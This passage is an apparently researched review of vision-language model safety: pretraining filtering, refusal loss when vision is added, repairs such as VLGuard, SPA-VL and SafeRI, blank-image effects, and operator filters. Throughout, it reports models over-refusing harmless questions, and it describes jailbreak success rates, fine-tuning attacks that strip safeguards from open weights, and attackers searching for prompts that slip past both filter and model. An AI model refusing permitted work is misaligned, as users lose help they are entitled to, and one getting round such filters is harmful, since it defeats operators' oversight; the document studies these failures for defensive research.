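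Safety tuning temporarily hid the effect of pretraining. Before the tuning, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a model with ordinary pretraining and 11% of the time against one with the safer pretraining. Immediately after it, attacks almost never succeeded against either model, but the gap reopened once the models were trained further on mathematics. A VLM's backbone also goes through a lot of harmless further training when developers add vision, so its pretraining data might affect how well its refusals survive that training, though the study did not test this.

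In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data instead of removing it. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity. Longpre and colleagues (2023) similarly found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it.

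Adding 4chan text also made the models more toxic at first but easier to correct. The next table compares a model without 4chan text and one with 10%, using prompts that often draw toxic replies. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
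| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Strong steering gave the model trained with 4chan text a score of 2.6, but it noticeably damaged the models' general ability to predict text, particularly that model's. Weak steering is more convincing because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage. For fine-tuning on good answers, the benefit was under two points.

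The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the model trained with 4chan text and 46% for the one trained only on clean data, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance. More toxic text isn't always better, since toxicity under steering began to rise again once the 4chan share went beyond 10%.

### Removing knowledge and changing behaviour

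O'Brien and colleagues got much better results from filtering, but they were trying to remove knowledge. They pretrained text models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their strong filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Compared with unfiltered models, the filtered models performed far worse on the removed topics and about as well on unrelated ones.

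The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas people can usually break existing safeguards within several hundred. That resistance would be valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports similar resistance from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. Filtering didn't harm alignment, and the results suggest that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other.

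O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering worked here but not for toxic text because it removes knowledge more effectively than propensities. Detailed scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't reconstruct them once those documents are gone, but it needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or go along with a harmful request. Their tests support this hypothesis, since filtered models from Maini and colleagues' study didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

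If the distinction between knowledge and propensity holds for pictures, it limits how much filtering can change the gap in refusals. Recognising an obscure extremist symbol takes knowledge, and a model that had never seen the symbol might describe it as a decoration. Declining to describe pornography is a propensity, which developers would have to teach separately.

An uploaded picture may also supply some of what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions on the removed topics, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A user who uploads an explicit photograph likewise includes the missing content in the prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can read a passage about an unfamiliar topic but may not be able to interpret a kind of picture it has never seen.

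Pornography would also be easier to put back into an open VLM than specialist biology, because anyone who wanted to teach the model to describe it could easily find pictures. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of obtaining good training data would hold back many attackers. They note that their biology material came from a wider collection of datasets and tests that had cost over $200,000 to make.

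All of these pretraining experiments used text-only models, and O'Brien and colleagues list multimodal models as future work. The nearest evidence for vision comes from changing an image encoder after training. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, which matches pictures with text and has served as the encoder in many VLMs. Earlier methods made CLIP safer by forcing each unsafe concept towards a fixed safe one, which damaged its performance on ordinary pictures. Their gentler method recovered up to 8 percentage points of the lost accuracy. But a VLM with an encoder altered this way might describe an explicit photograph as something innocent instead of refusing, and a moderator who relied on it would miss the photograph.

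## How adding vision weakens refusals and how safety tuning restores them

Developers usually train the backbone to refuse harmful written requests before they add vision, but the model loses some of that training when they do. A finished VLM may answer a request that its backbone would refuse, even without an image. Researchers have proposed that training on images overwrites the refusal behavior, or that the behavior remains in the weights but isn't triggered when the user attaches an image.

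### Training on examples that comply

Visual instruction tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers by making their words more likely. These answers describe a picture, read out a sign or count the sheep in a field, and hardly any of them decline. Over hundreds of thousands of examples, the model learns to answer straight away and gets almost no practice at refusing. Training usually changes the same weights that the backbone uses for text, so this tendency can carry over to requests without a picture.

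In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had already safety-tuned, with a VLM they built from it by training on LLaVA's image data. Before training, they removed every example that a text classifier or an NSFW image detector flagged. They gave both models the same written prompts, without images.

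| Test | Backbone | Finished VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Successful text jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The overall attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, so harmful training examples can't be the main reason for the loss. The last row supports the overwriting explanation. The backbone refused most of XSTest's harmless questions, which only sound dangerous, while the VLM had become more willing to answer questions of every kind. The VLM performed about as well as before on ordinary language tasks, which rules out general damage to the backbone.

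Zong and colleagues found a similar loss in MiniGPT-v2, another VLM built on Llama 2 Chat. In one test, Llama 2 Chat answered none of the plain harmful requests, while MiniGPT-v2 answered 19%.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two models' hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next, on harmful questions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It was close to 1 in the early layers and about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals. In the deepest layers it fell to about 0.2.

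A layer can change a lot without affecting refusals, so the researchers repeated the vision training with some layers frozen. Freezing layers 6 to 14 preserved more of the refusals than freezing the deepest layers, which had changed the most. But freezing layers 6 to 14 helped only modestly when the harmful material was in an image.

### What an attached image changes

The second explanation concerns the backbone's internal representation of the prompt. As a simplified picture, let the vector $h$ represent a written request and let $r$ be a direction that training has associated with harm. The model refuses when

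$$r \cdot h > b,$$

where $b$ is a threshold. An attached image shifts the representation by some amount $\delta$, so the model now refuses only when

$$r \cdot h + r \cdot \delta > b.$$

Suppose the refusal threshold is 5 and a harmful request scores 6, so the model refuses it. If adding an image lowers the score to 4, the model answers, although its weights haven't changed. On this account, even a blank image could change what a model refuses.

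In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent each model the same requests twice, once as text alone and once with a blank white image. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence. Each figure in the table comes from 100 requests.

| Model | Weights | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, blank image | Harmless requests refused, text only | Harmless requests refused, blank image |
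|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | Open | 48% | 81% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 4% | 7% | 38% | 37% |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 5% | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 18% | 0% | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 6% | 1% | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 11% | 5% | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 14% | 13% | 16% | 13% |

The open and closed models may not have received the same harmful requests, so the rows are safer to read across than down.

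Pixtral's results fit the second explanation. With the blank image, its replies changed from harmless to harmful on 37 requests and from harmful to harmless on only 4. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers rose by 39 percentage points. Overwriting can't account for either increase, because the same weights processed both versions of each request.

*MultiTrust-X* contains an older example that used non-blank images. It tested whether models would reveal private information from earlier in a conversation. MiniGPT-4-Llama2 refused every time when the conversation was text alone, 67% of the time with an irrelevant image and 24% with a relevant one. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51%, 26% and 1.5% of the time under the same three conditions.

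But the blank image made three of the four closed models refuse more, so $r \cdot \delta$ was positive for them in the simplified account. Their refusals of completely neutral instructions rose much less, and did not rise at all for Claude and GPT-4o-mini. This is what we would expect if the image mainly affected requests already near the threshold.

One open-weight model behaved like these closed ones. A blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless sensitive questions by about 30 points in each of three runs. The model ran locally without a filter, so the effect must come from the weights. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text didn't raise refusals, which rules out prompt length as the cause. For the two previous generations of Qwen, the increases were only 8 points and 1 point, and neither was statistically significant. This is a guess, but Alibaba may have trained the newer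 model on more harmful requests with pictures, which made it more likely to refuse when any picture is present.

The blank-image test shows that the mere presence of an image can change whether models refuse. Because the test measures only behaviour, it can't show whether this change comes from a shift along one direction inside the models.

An experiment by Zong and colleagues also suggests that refusals learned from text may not be triggered when a prompt includes an image. After they safety-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on written requests alone, it answered none of the plain harmful requests in a text-only test. But it still answered 85% of harmful written requests paired with a harmless picture, down from 87% before the tuning. The two tests used different requests, and those with pictures may have been less blatant, so the image may not explain the whole difference.

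Both causes probably contributed to the weak refusals of early open VLMs. Lee and colleagues' model had stopped refusing many text-only prompts. It gave harmful answers to 96% of the prompts in three multimodal tests, 42 points more than with text-only prompts. The multimodal tests used different prompts, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of adding an image.

### Supervised tuning with VLGuard

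VLGuard is a small dataset that Zong and colleagues made to teach VLMs to refuse. Its training set has about 3,000 examples built from 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a reply explaining what is wrong with the image. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, a harmless one with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. The images come from existing collections, including one of hateful memes, and GPT-4V wrote the instructions and replies.

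The researchers either tuned a finished VLM on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary examples, or mixed VLGuard into the original visual instruction tuning, where it made up 0.3% of LLaVA's data. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of prompts answered without a refusal.

| Training | Harmful request, harmless image | Harmful image | FigStep jailbreaks | Harmless questions refused |
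|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard alone, afterwards | 0.5% | 0.0% | Not reported | 58.4% |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples, afterwards | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| VLGuard mixed into the original training | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 17.6% |

Tuning the finished model took less than an hour on two A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. Its average score on general vision tasks rose from 61.4 to 62.8. It refused more harmless questions than the original VLM but fewer than Vicuna, the language model it was built on, which refused 26%. Without the ordinary examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions.

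The rates on the first two tests are near zero partly because the researchers built VLGuard's training and test sets the same way, which made them similar. FigStep is a more independent test because other researchers built it. The model also generalized beyond the subjects it was trained on. When VLGuard's researchers left out all the training examples about privacy, it still refused every harmful image in that category.

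In a small evaluation, three people compared answers from before and after the tuning. They preferred the tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers for at least 93% of harmful inputs and had no clear preference for harmless ones. Attacks that use the model's weights still made the tuned models more harmful, though less so than the originals.

The success of the mixed version supports the idea that vision training weakens refusals because its examples lack them. Lee and colleagues restored refusals less fully when they mixed VLGuard into the training of their Llama 2 model. Harmful answers to multimodal prompts fell from 96% to 3%, but successful attacks with text alone fell only from 54% to 45%. Most of those text prompts were jailbreaks, and training on a few refusals of plain requests may not be enough to stop them.

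When Lee and colleagues applied VLGuard after the vision training instead, both rates fell below 1%, but the model refused 73% of harmless questions. Its average score on vision tasks dropped from 64 to 42. Nearly all of that drop came from one multiple-choice test, where it scored 2%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. It lost five and three points on the other two tests. Lee and colleagues apparently used VLGuard without ordinary examples in this step, and Zong and colleagues' results suggest that adding some would have avoided much of the over-refusal.

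Lee and colleagues found another way to recover the lost ability. They averaged the weights of this overcautious model with those of a version trained on more image conversations:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\mathrm{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\mathrm{conversation}}$$

The merged model was about as resistant to harmful requests as the overcautious model and kept most of the other model's visual ability. Merging needs no further training once both models exist.

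### Preference training with SPA-VL

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour the better one, whereas supervised tuning gives it a single answer to imitate. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides 100,788 such pairs for VLMs, each with an image and a question. The images came from LAION-5B, Google's Gemini wrote the questions, and twelve open and closed models supplied the answers. GPT-4V judged which answer in each pair was more harmless and helpful, then judged again with the order reversed to reduce bias towards whichever came first.

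The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs with two methods, one of which was direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the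 loss responds to departures from the frozen copy.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the logarithm for the preferred answer to 2 and lowers the one for the rejected answer to −3. The expression in the large brackets is then $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss falls to 0.47.

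DPO can teach a model to prefer a bad answer to a worse one because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. This matters for SPA-VL because a safety classifier judged 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Lee and colleagues tested DPO on a VLM built from Tulu 2, which has the same architecture as Llama 2. They compared SPA-VL with SafeRLHF, a text-only safety preference dataset.

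| Training | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, multimodal | Harmless questions refused | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3 |
| DPO on SafeRLHF (text) | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4 |
| DPO on SPA-VL (images and text) | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3 |

Training on text preferences reduced harmful answers to written requests but hardly reduced harmful answers to images. Zong and colleagues found much the same for supervised tuning. Training on SPA-VL greatly reduced both, but the model then refused 42% of harmless questions, nearly three times as many as before.

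### Repairs compared on the same model

For *MultiTrust-X*, Zhang and colleagues applied several fixes to LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran the full benchmark on each version. Two of the methods, ECSO and ETA, leave the weights unchanged and intervene when the model answers. ECSO converts the image into text that the backbone can react to, while ETA evaluates the safety of the response and then adjusts it. They also proposed their own method, RESA, which trains the model to reason about possible risks before it replies. For this, they had GPT-4o add written reasoning to VLGuard's answers and to 10,000 ordinary examples.

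The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is better in every column. The toxicity score covers descriptions of NSFW pictures, among other tasks.

| Repair | Toxicity | Jailbreaks | Perception and reasoning | Average of all aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 37.4 | 54.1 | 48.5 |
| VLGuard | 79.0 | 97.6 | 48.0 | 67.4 |
| SPA-VL | 68.1 | 91.8 | 48.1 | 66.0 |
| ECSO | 62.3 | 59.2 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
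| ETA | 71.4 | 74.1 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| RESA | 82.2 | 98.7 | 54.5 | 66.3 |

Safety tuning on VLGuard's 2,000 images raised LLaVA's average above that of Phi-3.5-Vision, the best open model in the original ranking, and above those of the closed Qwen-VL-Plus, Hunyuan-V and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Refusals raise the average on many tasks, including some where a refusal isn't very useful, so the higher score doesn't mean LLaVA became better in every way. But the result shows that much of the difference between these models came from a small amount of safety tuning.

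LLaVA scored about six points lower for perception and reasoning after safety tuning on either VLGuard or SPA-VL, whereas Zong and colleagues measured no loss of visual ability from VLGuard. The two results come from different tests, so the loss appears on some tasks and not on others. Adding ordinary examples to the tuning data recovered part of the loss but never all of it, even when Zhang and colleagues used 15,000.

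Replacing VLGuard's examples with 2,000 of the preferred answers from SPA-VL, fewer of which are direct refusals, lowered the score for resisting multimodal jailbreaks from 99.6 to 57.5. The score for identifying risky objects rose from 67.3 to 76.8, because the model trained on VLGuard had evidently learned from its refusals to apologise, and often began with "I'm sorry" even when the user only wanted to know what was dangerous.

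DPO worked better than supervised tuning when both used SPA-VL, scoring 77.9 on multimodal jailbreaks compared with 51.1 for supervised tuning. However, the researchers used a ready-made DPO model and trained the supervised one themselves, so different training settings may explain some of the gap.

ECSO and ETA preserved more of the model's abilities but gave less protection. Both rely on the underlying model to produce a safe reply once they detect a problem, and LLaVA had little safety tuning.

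RESA was the only repair that kept perception and reasoning at the original level. It also used twice as many ordinary examples as the VLGuard version, which could account for some of the benefit. In a closer comparison using only safety data, the version with added reasoning scored 55.0 on harder visual questions, compared with 50.8 for the version without it. Both resisted nearly all jailbreaks. RESA's score of 69.7, the highest among open models, came from a version with an image encoder hardened against distorted images. Without that encoder, RESA's average was slightly below VLGuard's.

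### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

All the repairs that change the model's weights affect harmless answers as well as harmful ones. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by applying a correction only when an answer is becoming unsafe.

Before each new token, SafeRI uses a small classifier to estimate, from the model's last hidden state, the probability that the answer is about to turn harmful. If that probability exceeds 0.8, SafeRI activates a small set of additional weights for the next eight tokens to steer the answer towards a refusal or a safe alternative. The eight-token window restarts if the classifier still detects a risk. Otherwise, the original model takes over.

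To train the additional weights, the researchers cut off unsafe answers based on SPA-VL just before they became harmful, then added a sentence such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. These examples trained the weights to switch to a safe response partway through an answer, which VLGuard's complete refusals don't teach.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. XSTest here combines harmless questions the model should answer with harmful ones it should refuse.

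| Version | Safety average | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
| SafeRI | 88.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| Same correction, always on | 89.4 | 81.3 | 60.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 86.9 | 45.0 |

SafeRI achieved nearly the same safety as leaving the correction on, without the over-refusal and with almost no loss of ability. The comparison with DPO is less convincing, because DPO lowered this model's general ability by 23 points but lowered that of Lee and colleagues' model by only 4. Better-tuned DPO might have done much better here.

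SafeRI also seems less selective than you would think from its averages. When the correction is off, the model should answer exactly as the original does. But the smaller Qwen3.5-2B's score rose from 64 to 73 on one test of ordinary visual questions and fell from 71 to 66 on another, so the correction must have switched on for quite a few harmless questions.

The improvement in safety was small because Qwen3.5-9B already responded safely to almost all the harmful prompts. Without any repair, 95.5% of its replies to SPA-VL's harmful test questions were harmless, and it handled 99.6% of the plain harmful text requests safely. LLaVA-1.5 and the Llama 2 model were far less safe before they were repaired. SafeRI therefore shows how to reduce the remaining failures of a model that already refuses well, but it doesn't show how to repair one that has lost its refusals.

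### Harmless apart, harmful together

A request for a funny caption and a photograph of a war cemetery are each harmless, but together they may lead to something cruel. SIUO, short for "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output", is a benchmark of such combinations. A model can't pass it by checking the picture and the words separately.

Lee and colleagues' Llama 2 VLM gave unsafe answers to 96% of the prompts in SIUO, one of their multimodal tests. After they mixed VLGuard into the training, the rate was still 39.5%, although it fell to 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and zero on FigStep. The model had learned to refuse obviously harmful material but often missed harm that arose from combining an image with an instruction. VLGuard's design may explain this, since in each of its harmful examples either the image or the instruction is harmful by itself.

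Applying VLGuard after the vision training reduced the rate of unsafe answers on SIUO to 7.2%, and DPO with SPA-VL reduced the Tulu 2 model's rate from 91% to 7.8%. But these two models also refused 73% and 42% of harmless questions, respectively. Lee and colleagues counted only unsafe answers on SIUO, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The low rates may reflect general caution more than an understanding of the combinations of image and text.

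MSSBench avoids this problem by pairing requests with both safe and unsafe scenes. A model has to help in the safe scene and hold back in the unsafe one, so always answering or always refusing scores about 50%. On its chat questions, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.3% and Llama 3.2 Vision 52.5%. SafeRI raised Qwen's score to 56.9%. The always-on correction raised it to 66.1%, but also increased over-refusal and reduced general ability, as described above. These models reliably refuse plain harmful requests but barely distinguish between safe and unsafe settings for the same request.

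HoliSafe (2026) covers these combinations along with more obvious ones. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which uses HoliSafe to train a detector of unsafe prompts, explains the benchmark's three-letter labels. The letters show whether the image, the text and the combination, in that order, are safe (S) or unsafe (U). An explicit photograph with the words "describe this image" would be USU if the benchmark counts describing it as unsafe. The war cemetery would be SSU. The other types are SUU, UUU and the entirely safe SSS, which is used to measure over-refusal.

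However, HoliSafe may be a weaker test of combinations than its labels imply. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) checked whether 14 models could separate SSU from SSS cases without the picture. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, one model scored 0.914 from the text alone, and half of the models did better with the text alone than with the scene. The SSU questions evidently sound riskier than the SSS ones. Tuning a model on HoliSafe might therefore teach it to react to wording when the aim was to make it use the picture.

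Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VSCBench*, used 3,600 image and text pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety. They tried four ways of making models refuse the unsafe pairs and answer the safe ones. Some worked but also made the models less useful. No repair tested so far has clearly solved this part of the problem with only a small loss of usefulness.

### Why many open models shipped without image safety tuning

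Zhang and colleagues noted that most open VLMs in *MultiTrust-X* lacked the careful safety tuning that Microsoft gave its Phi models. They attributed GPT-4 and Claude's lead to "extensive alignment efforts and integrated safety mechanisms", but they inferred this from the models' scores and couldn't inspect the training.

A developer's failure to mention safety tuning is poor evidence that it did none. Google reported safety tuning for the open Gemma 4, while Alibaba named no safety phase for Qwen3-VL. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of plain harmful requests in the blank-image study, a lower rate than any of the four closed models.

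Computing power can't have been a serious obstacle for the models that did lack it, since Zong and colleagues repaired one in under an hour. The researchers who studied the problem document some other reasons:

- Developers had no public dataset for the purpose before 2024. Zong and colleagues describe VLGuard, which appeared that February, as the first they knew of.
- The field had no standard practice. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of attention to the ethical side of adding vision.
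- The repairs have measurable costs. A developer who used VLGuard or SPA-VL carelessly could lose several points on the benchmarks that customers compare, and get a model that refuses harmless questions.

The first two help explain why models from 2023 refused so little, but they do little to excuse later models. All three come from outside researchers, and developers' actual reasons may have been different. Some developers may have assumed the backbone's refusals would carry over to images, and others may have built their VLMs for research and left safety to whoever turned them into products, but these are guesses.

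By 2026, most of the best-known open model families had safety tuning. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 refuse most plain harmful requests, while Pixtral 12B, from 2024, answered about half of them even without a picture. However, tests of the newer Qwen models mainly measure whether they refuse harmful requests, not whether they decline to describe NSFW pictures. VLGuard reduced the rate at which LLaVA answered prompts about harmful images from 73% to almost zero, using fewer than a thousand such images. If a developer with Alibaba's resources releases a model that still describes pornography on request, it more likely chose to allow this than lacked the technical means to prevent it.

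## Filters and monitoring around the model, and changes after download

Safety tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the tuning. A filter is a separate program that runs on the operator's server and isn't part of the download. Two people using identical weights can therefore see very different refusal rates if one uses a company's endpoint and the other runs the model at home. The person at home can also alter the weights.

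### The controls on a hosted model

An operator can intervene before the model receives a request, after it answers, or days later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers as a primary layer of defence for its language models, in addition to training the models to respond safely.

In ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to OpenAI's system card, text classifiers check a request before generation begins, image classifiers check any pictures the user supplies, and the system analyses the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same foundations, with added safeguards for the newer model.

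A VLM produces text instead of a picture, but an operator can put filters in the same places. The explicit photograph with the words "describe this image" might go through these stages:

1. Input classifiers check the words and the photograph, and the operator may compare the photograph's hash with those of known abuse images. An October 2025 overview by OpenAI lists hash matching and blocklists among its guardrails.
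2. The model answers or refuses.
3. An output classifier checks the answer. It can catch an explicit description even if the input classifier misjudged the photograph, but a coy description may get through.
4. Account monitoring looks for repeated violations across a user's requests.
5. The company warns, suspends or bans the user.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced new penalties for trying to obtain or create sexual material involving children. When the company flags an attempt, it deletes the conversation, suspends the user from ChatGPT for 24 hours and points them to specialist support. Repeat offenders could face longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the police, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Benchmarks usually miss this kind of protection because they count each prompt separately and ignore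 bans that would prevent further attempts. Account penalties don't affect someone running a private copy of a model, since they don't need an account to use it.

The operator can also change the classifiers, their thresholds or the model itself without changing the endpoint's address, and customers may not notice. A score for a hosted model therefore describes the system on the day of the test. A downloaded file contains the same weights years later, which makes a test easy to repeat. But a developer who corrects a fault has to persuade every user to download a new version.

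### What a filter does to the failure rate

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful prompts, and an operator adds a filter that blocks 90% of all harmful prompts before they reach the model. If the filter's and the model's errors are independent, the system gives harmful answers to $0.10 \times 0.40 = 4\%$ of harmful prompts. Without the filter, the same weights give harmful answers to 40%, ten times as many.

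The filter also raises the refusal rate if testers count its notice as a refusal. If the model refuses the other 60% of the prompts, the rate is then 96% for the hosted system and 60% for the local copy.

In practice, the errors may be correlated. Let $m$ be the share of prompts with which the model complies, $f$ the share that the filter misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two kinds of error. The failure rate is then

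$$P(\text{failure}) = mf + \rho\sqrt{m(1-m)\,f(1-f)}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 prompts, of which the filter always misses 100.

| How the errors are related | $\rho$ | Missed prompts that the model answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses only prompts that the model refuses | −0.27 | 0 | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 0 | 40 | 4% |
| The errors tend to coincide | 0.20 | 69 | 6.9% |
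| The filter misses only prompts that the model answers | 0.41 | 100 | 10% |

The filter stops 900 of the 1,000 prompts regardless of how the model would respond, so the hosted system can fail on at most 10% of them. Its failure rate is therefore at most a quarter of that of the bare weights.

How often the filter and the model make the same errors depends on what they have in common. If a developer trained both on the same examples, an unusual disguise may fool both. An image classifier should have different weaknesses from a VLM that refuses mainly written requests. The VLM might describe a pornographic photograph because the accompanying text was innocent, but the classifier is good at catching plain pornographic photographs. Filters may therefore help more with ordinary NSFW pictures than with jailbreaks. An attacker who can keep trying will also look for prompts that defeat both, and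 the filter may stop far fewer than 90% of those.

### A system compared with a bare model

In Wang and colleagues' video test, only the closed models ran on their developers' servers. On average, Claude and GPT-4o refused 58% of the NSFW videos, and the open-weight models refused 6%. A filter could produce that whole difference without any change to the weights. If a model refuses 6% of the videos by itself and an independent filter stops 55%, then $0.94 \times 0.45 = 0.42$ of the videos get an answer and the system refuses 58%.

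A filter does not need to be very accurate to catch 55% of NSFW material. Bao and colleagues' moderation system, built on the open-weight MiniCPM-V, correctly classified 96% of a pornography test set. Wang and colleagues' videos also included hate speech and self-harm, which are harder to classify, but a filter could miss most of those and still catch 55% overall if enough of the videos showed pornography or violence.

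A filter could explain the difference, but it may not be the cause. Google also served its Gemini models from its own servers, and they refused only 5% of the videos. In the blank-image study, adding a white square made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse many more harmless questions. An image classifier would have found nothing objectionable in the square, so the increase more likely came from the model.

The Appen study avoided the lopsided comparison by using hosted endpoints for every model, but Ford and colleagues note that they could not see the moderation layers.

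A biology benchmark shows how much refusal can depend on the service used to access a model. *RefusalBench* sent identical biology questions to 19 models in May 2026, and their strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider predicted refusal, but the developer's jurisdiction did not. Using Anthropic's endpoint multiplied the odds of refusal by 21, so a question that other models refuse 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) would be refused 70% of the time. The estimate is rough because there were so few models. Its wider confidence interval runs from about 6 to 78, which would put the refusal rate for that question anywhere from 39% to 90%.

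*RefusalBench* attributes this effect to the access path rather than the model's weights, because 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals had the same reason code. That suggests a small set of stock refusals of the kind a filter would return, but a model can also learn stock refusals in training. Anthropic's weights are available to customers only through hosted services, so outside testers can't compare the hosted system with the model alone. The study is good evidence that the whole system refuses more, but weaker evidence that the filter is the reason.

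### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Most benchmark papers mention only in passing, if at all, that their closed models came with filters. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes its test setup openly in *Toward a safer future* (2026). For its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, it tests closed models at their developers' own endpoints and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers.

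The purpose is to simulate how "a motivated actor" could use each model. Such a person can't remove the filters on OpenAI's servers, but can run an open-weight model on their own computer without a filter. The uneven set-up suits that purpose, but it is a poor way to judge which developer trained its model better to refuse, or what people experience when they use an open-weight model through a filtered service.

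The index combines five tests. Four are adapted from the public evaluations FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques. The launch charts list 56 models.

Scale AI's *Fortress* tests models with over 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal or financial schemes. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart. A panel of language models judges the answers using criteria specific to each prompt. Each tested model gets one score for its tendency to produce harmful content and another for refusing the harmless prompts.

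Artificial Analysis likewise scores models on both harmful and harmless requests. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving the refusals more weight. A model that refused everything would therefore not get the best score. An endpoint's filter can raise the refusal rate for harmful requests, but its false alarms can also block harmless ones. Open-weight models tested without a filter get neither the extra refusals nor the false alarms.

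Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API (the service customers use to reach the model) from refusals by the model itself. This is more informative than a single refusal rate, but it still doesn't show how the model would behave without the API's filter. Suppose an API blocks 70 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 20 of the 30 that get through, so the system refuses 90 in total. Without the filter, the model would refuse between 20 and 90 of the prompts, depending on how it handled the 70 that had been blocked. Its 67% refusal rate on the other 30 isn't a reliable guide to those 70, because the filter probably removed the most blatant prompts.

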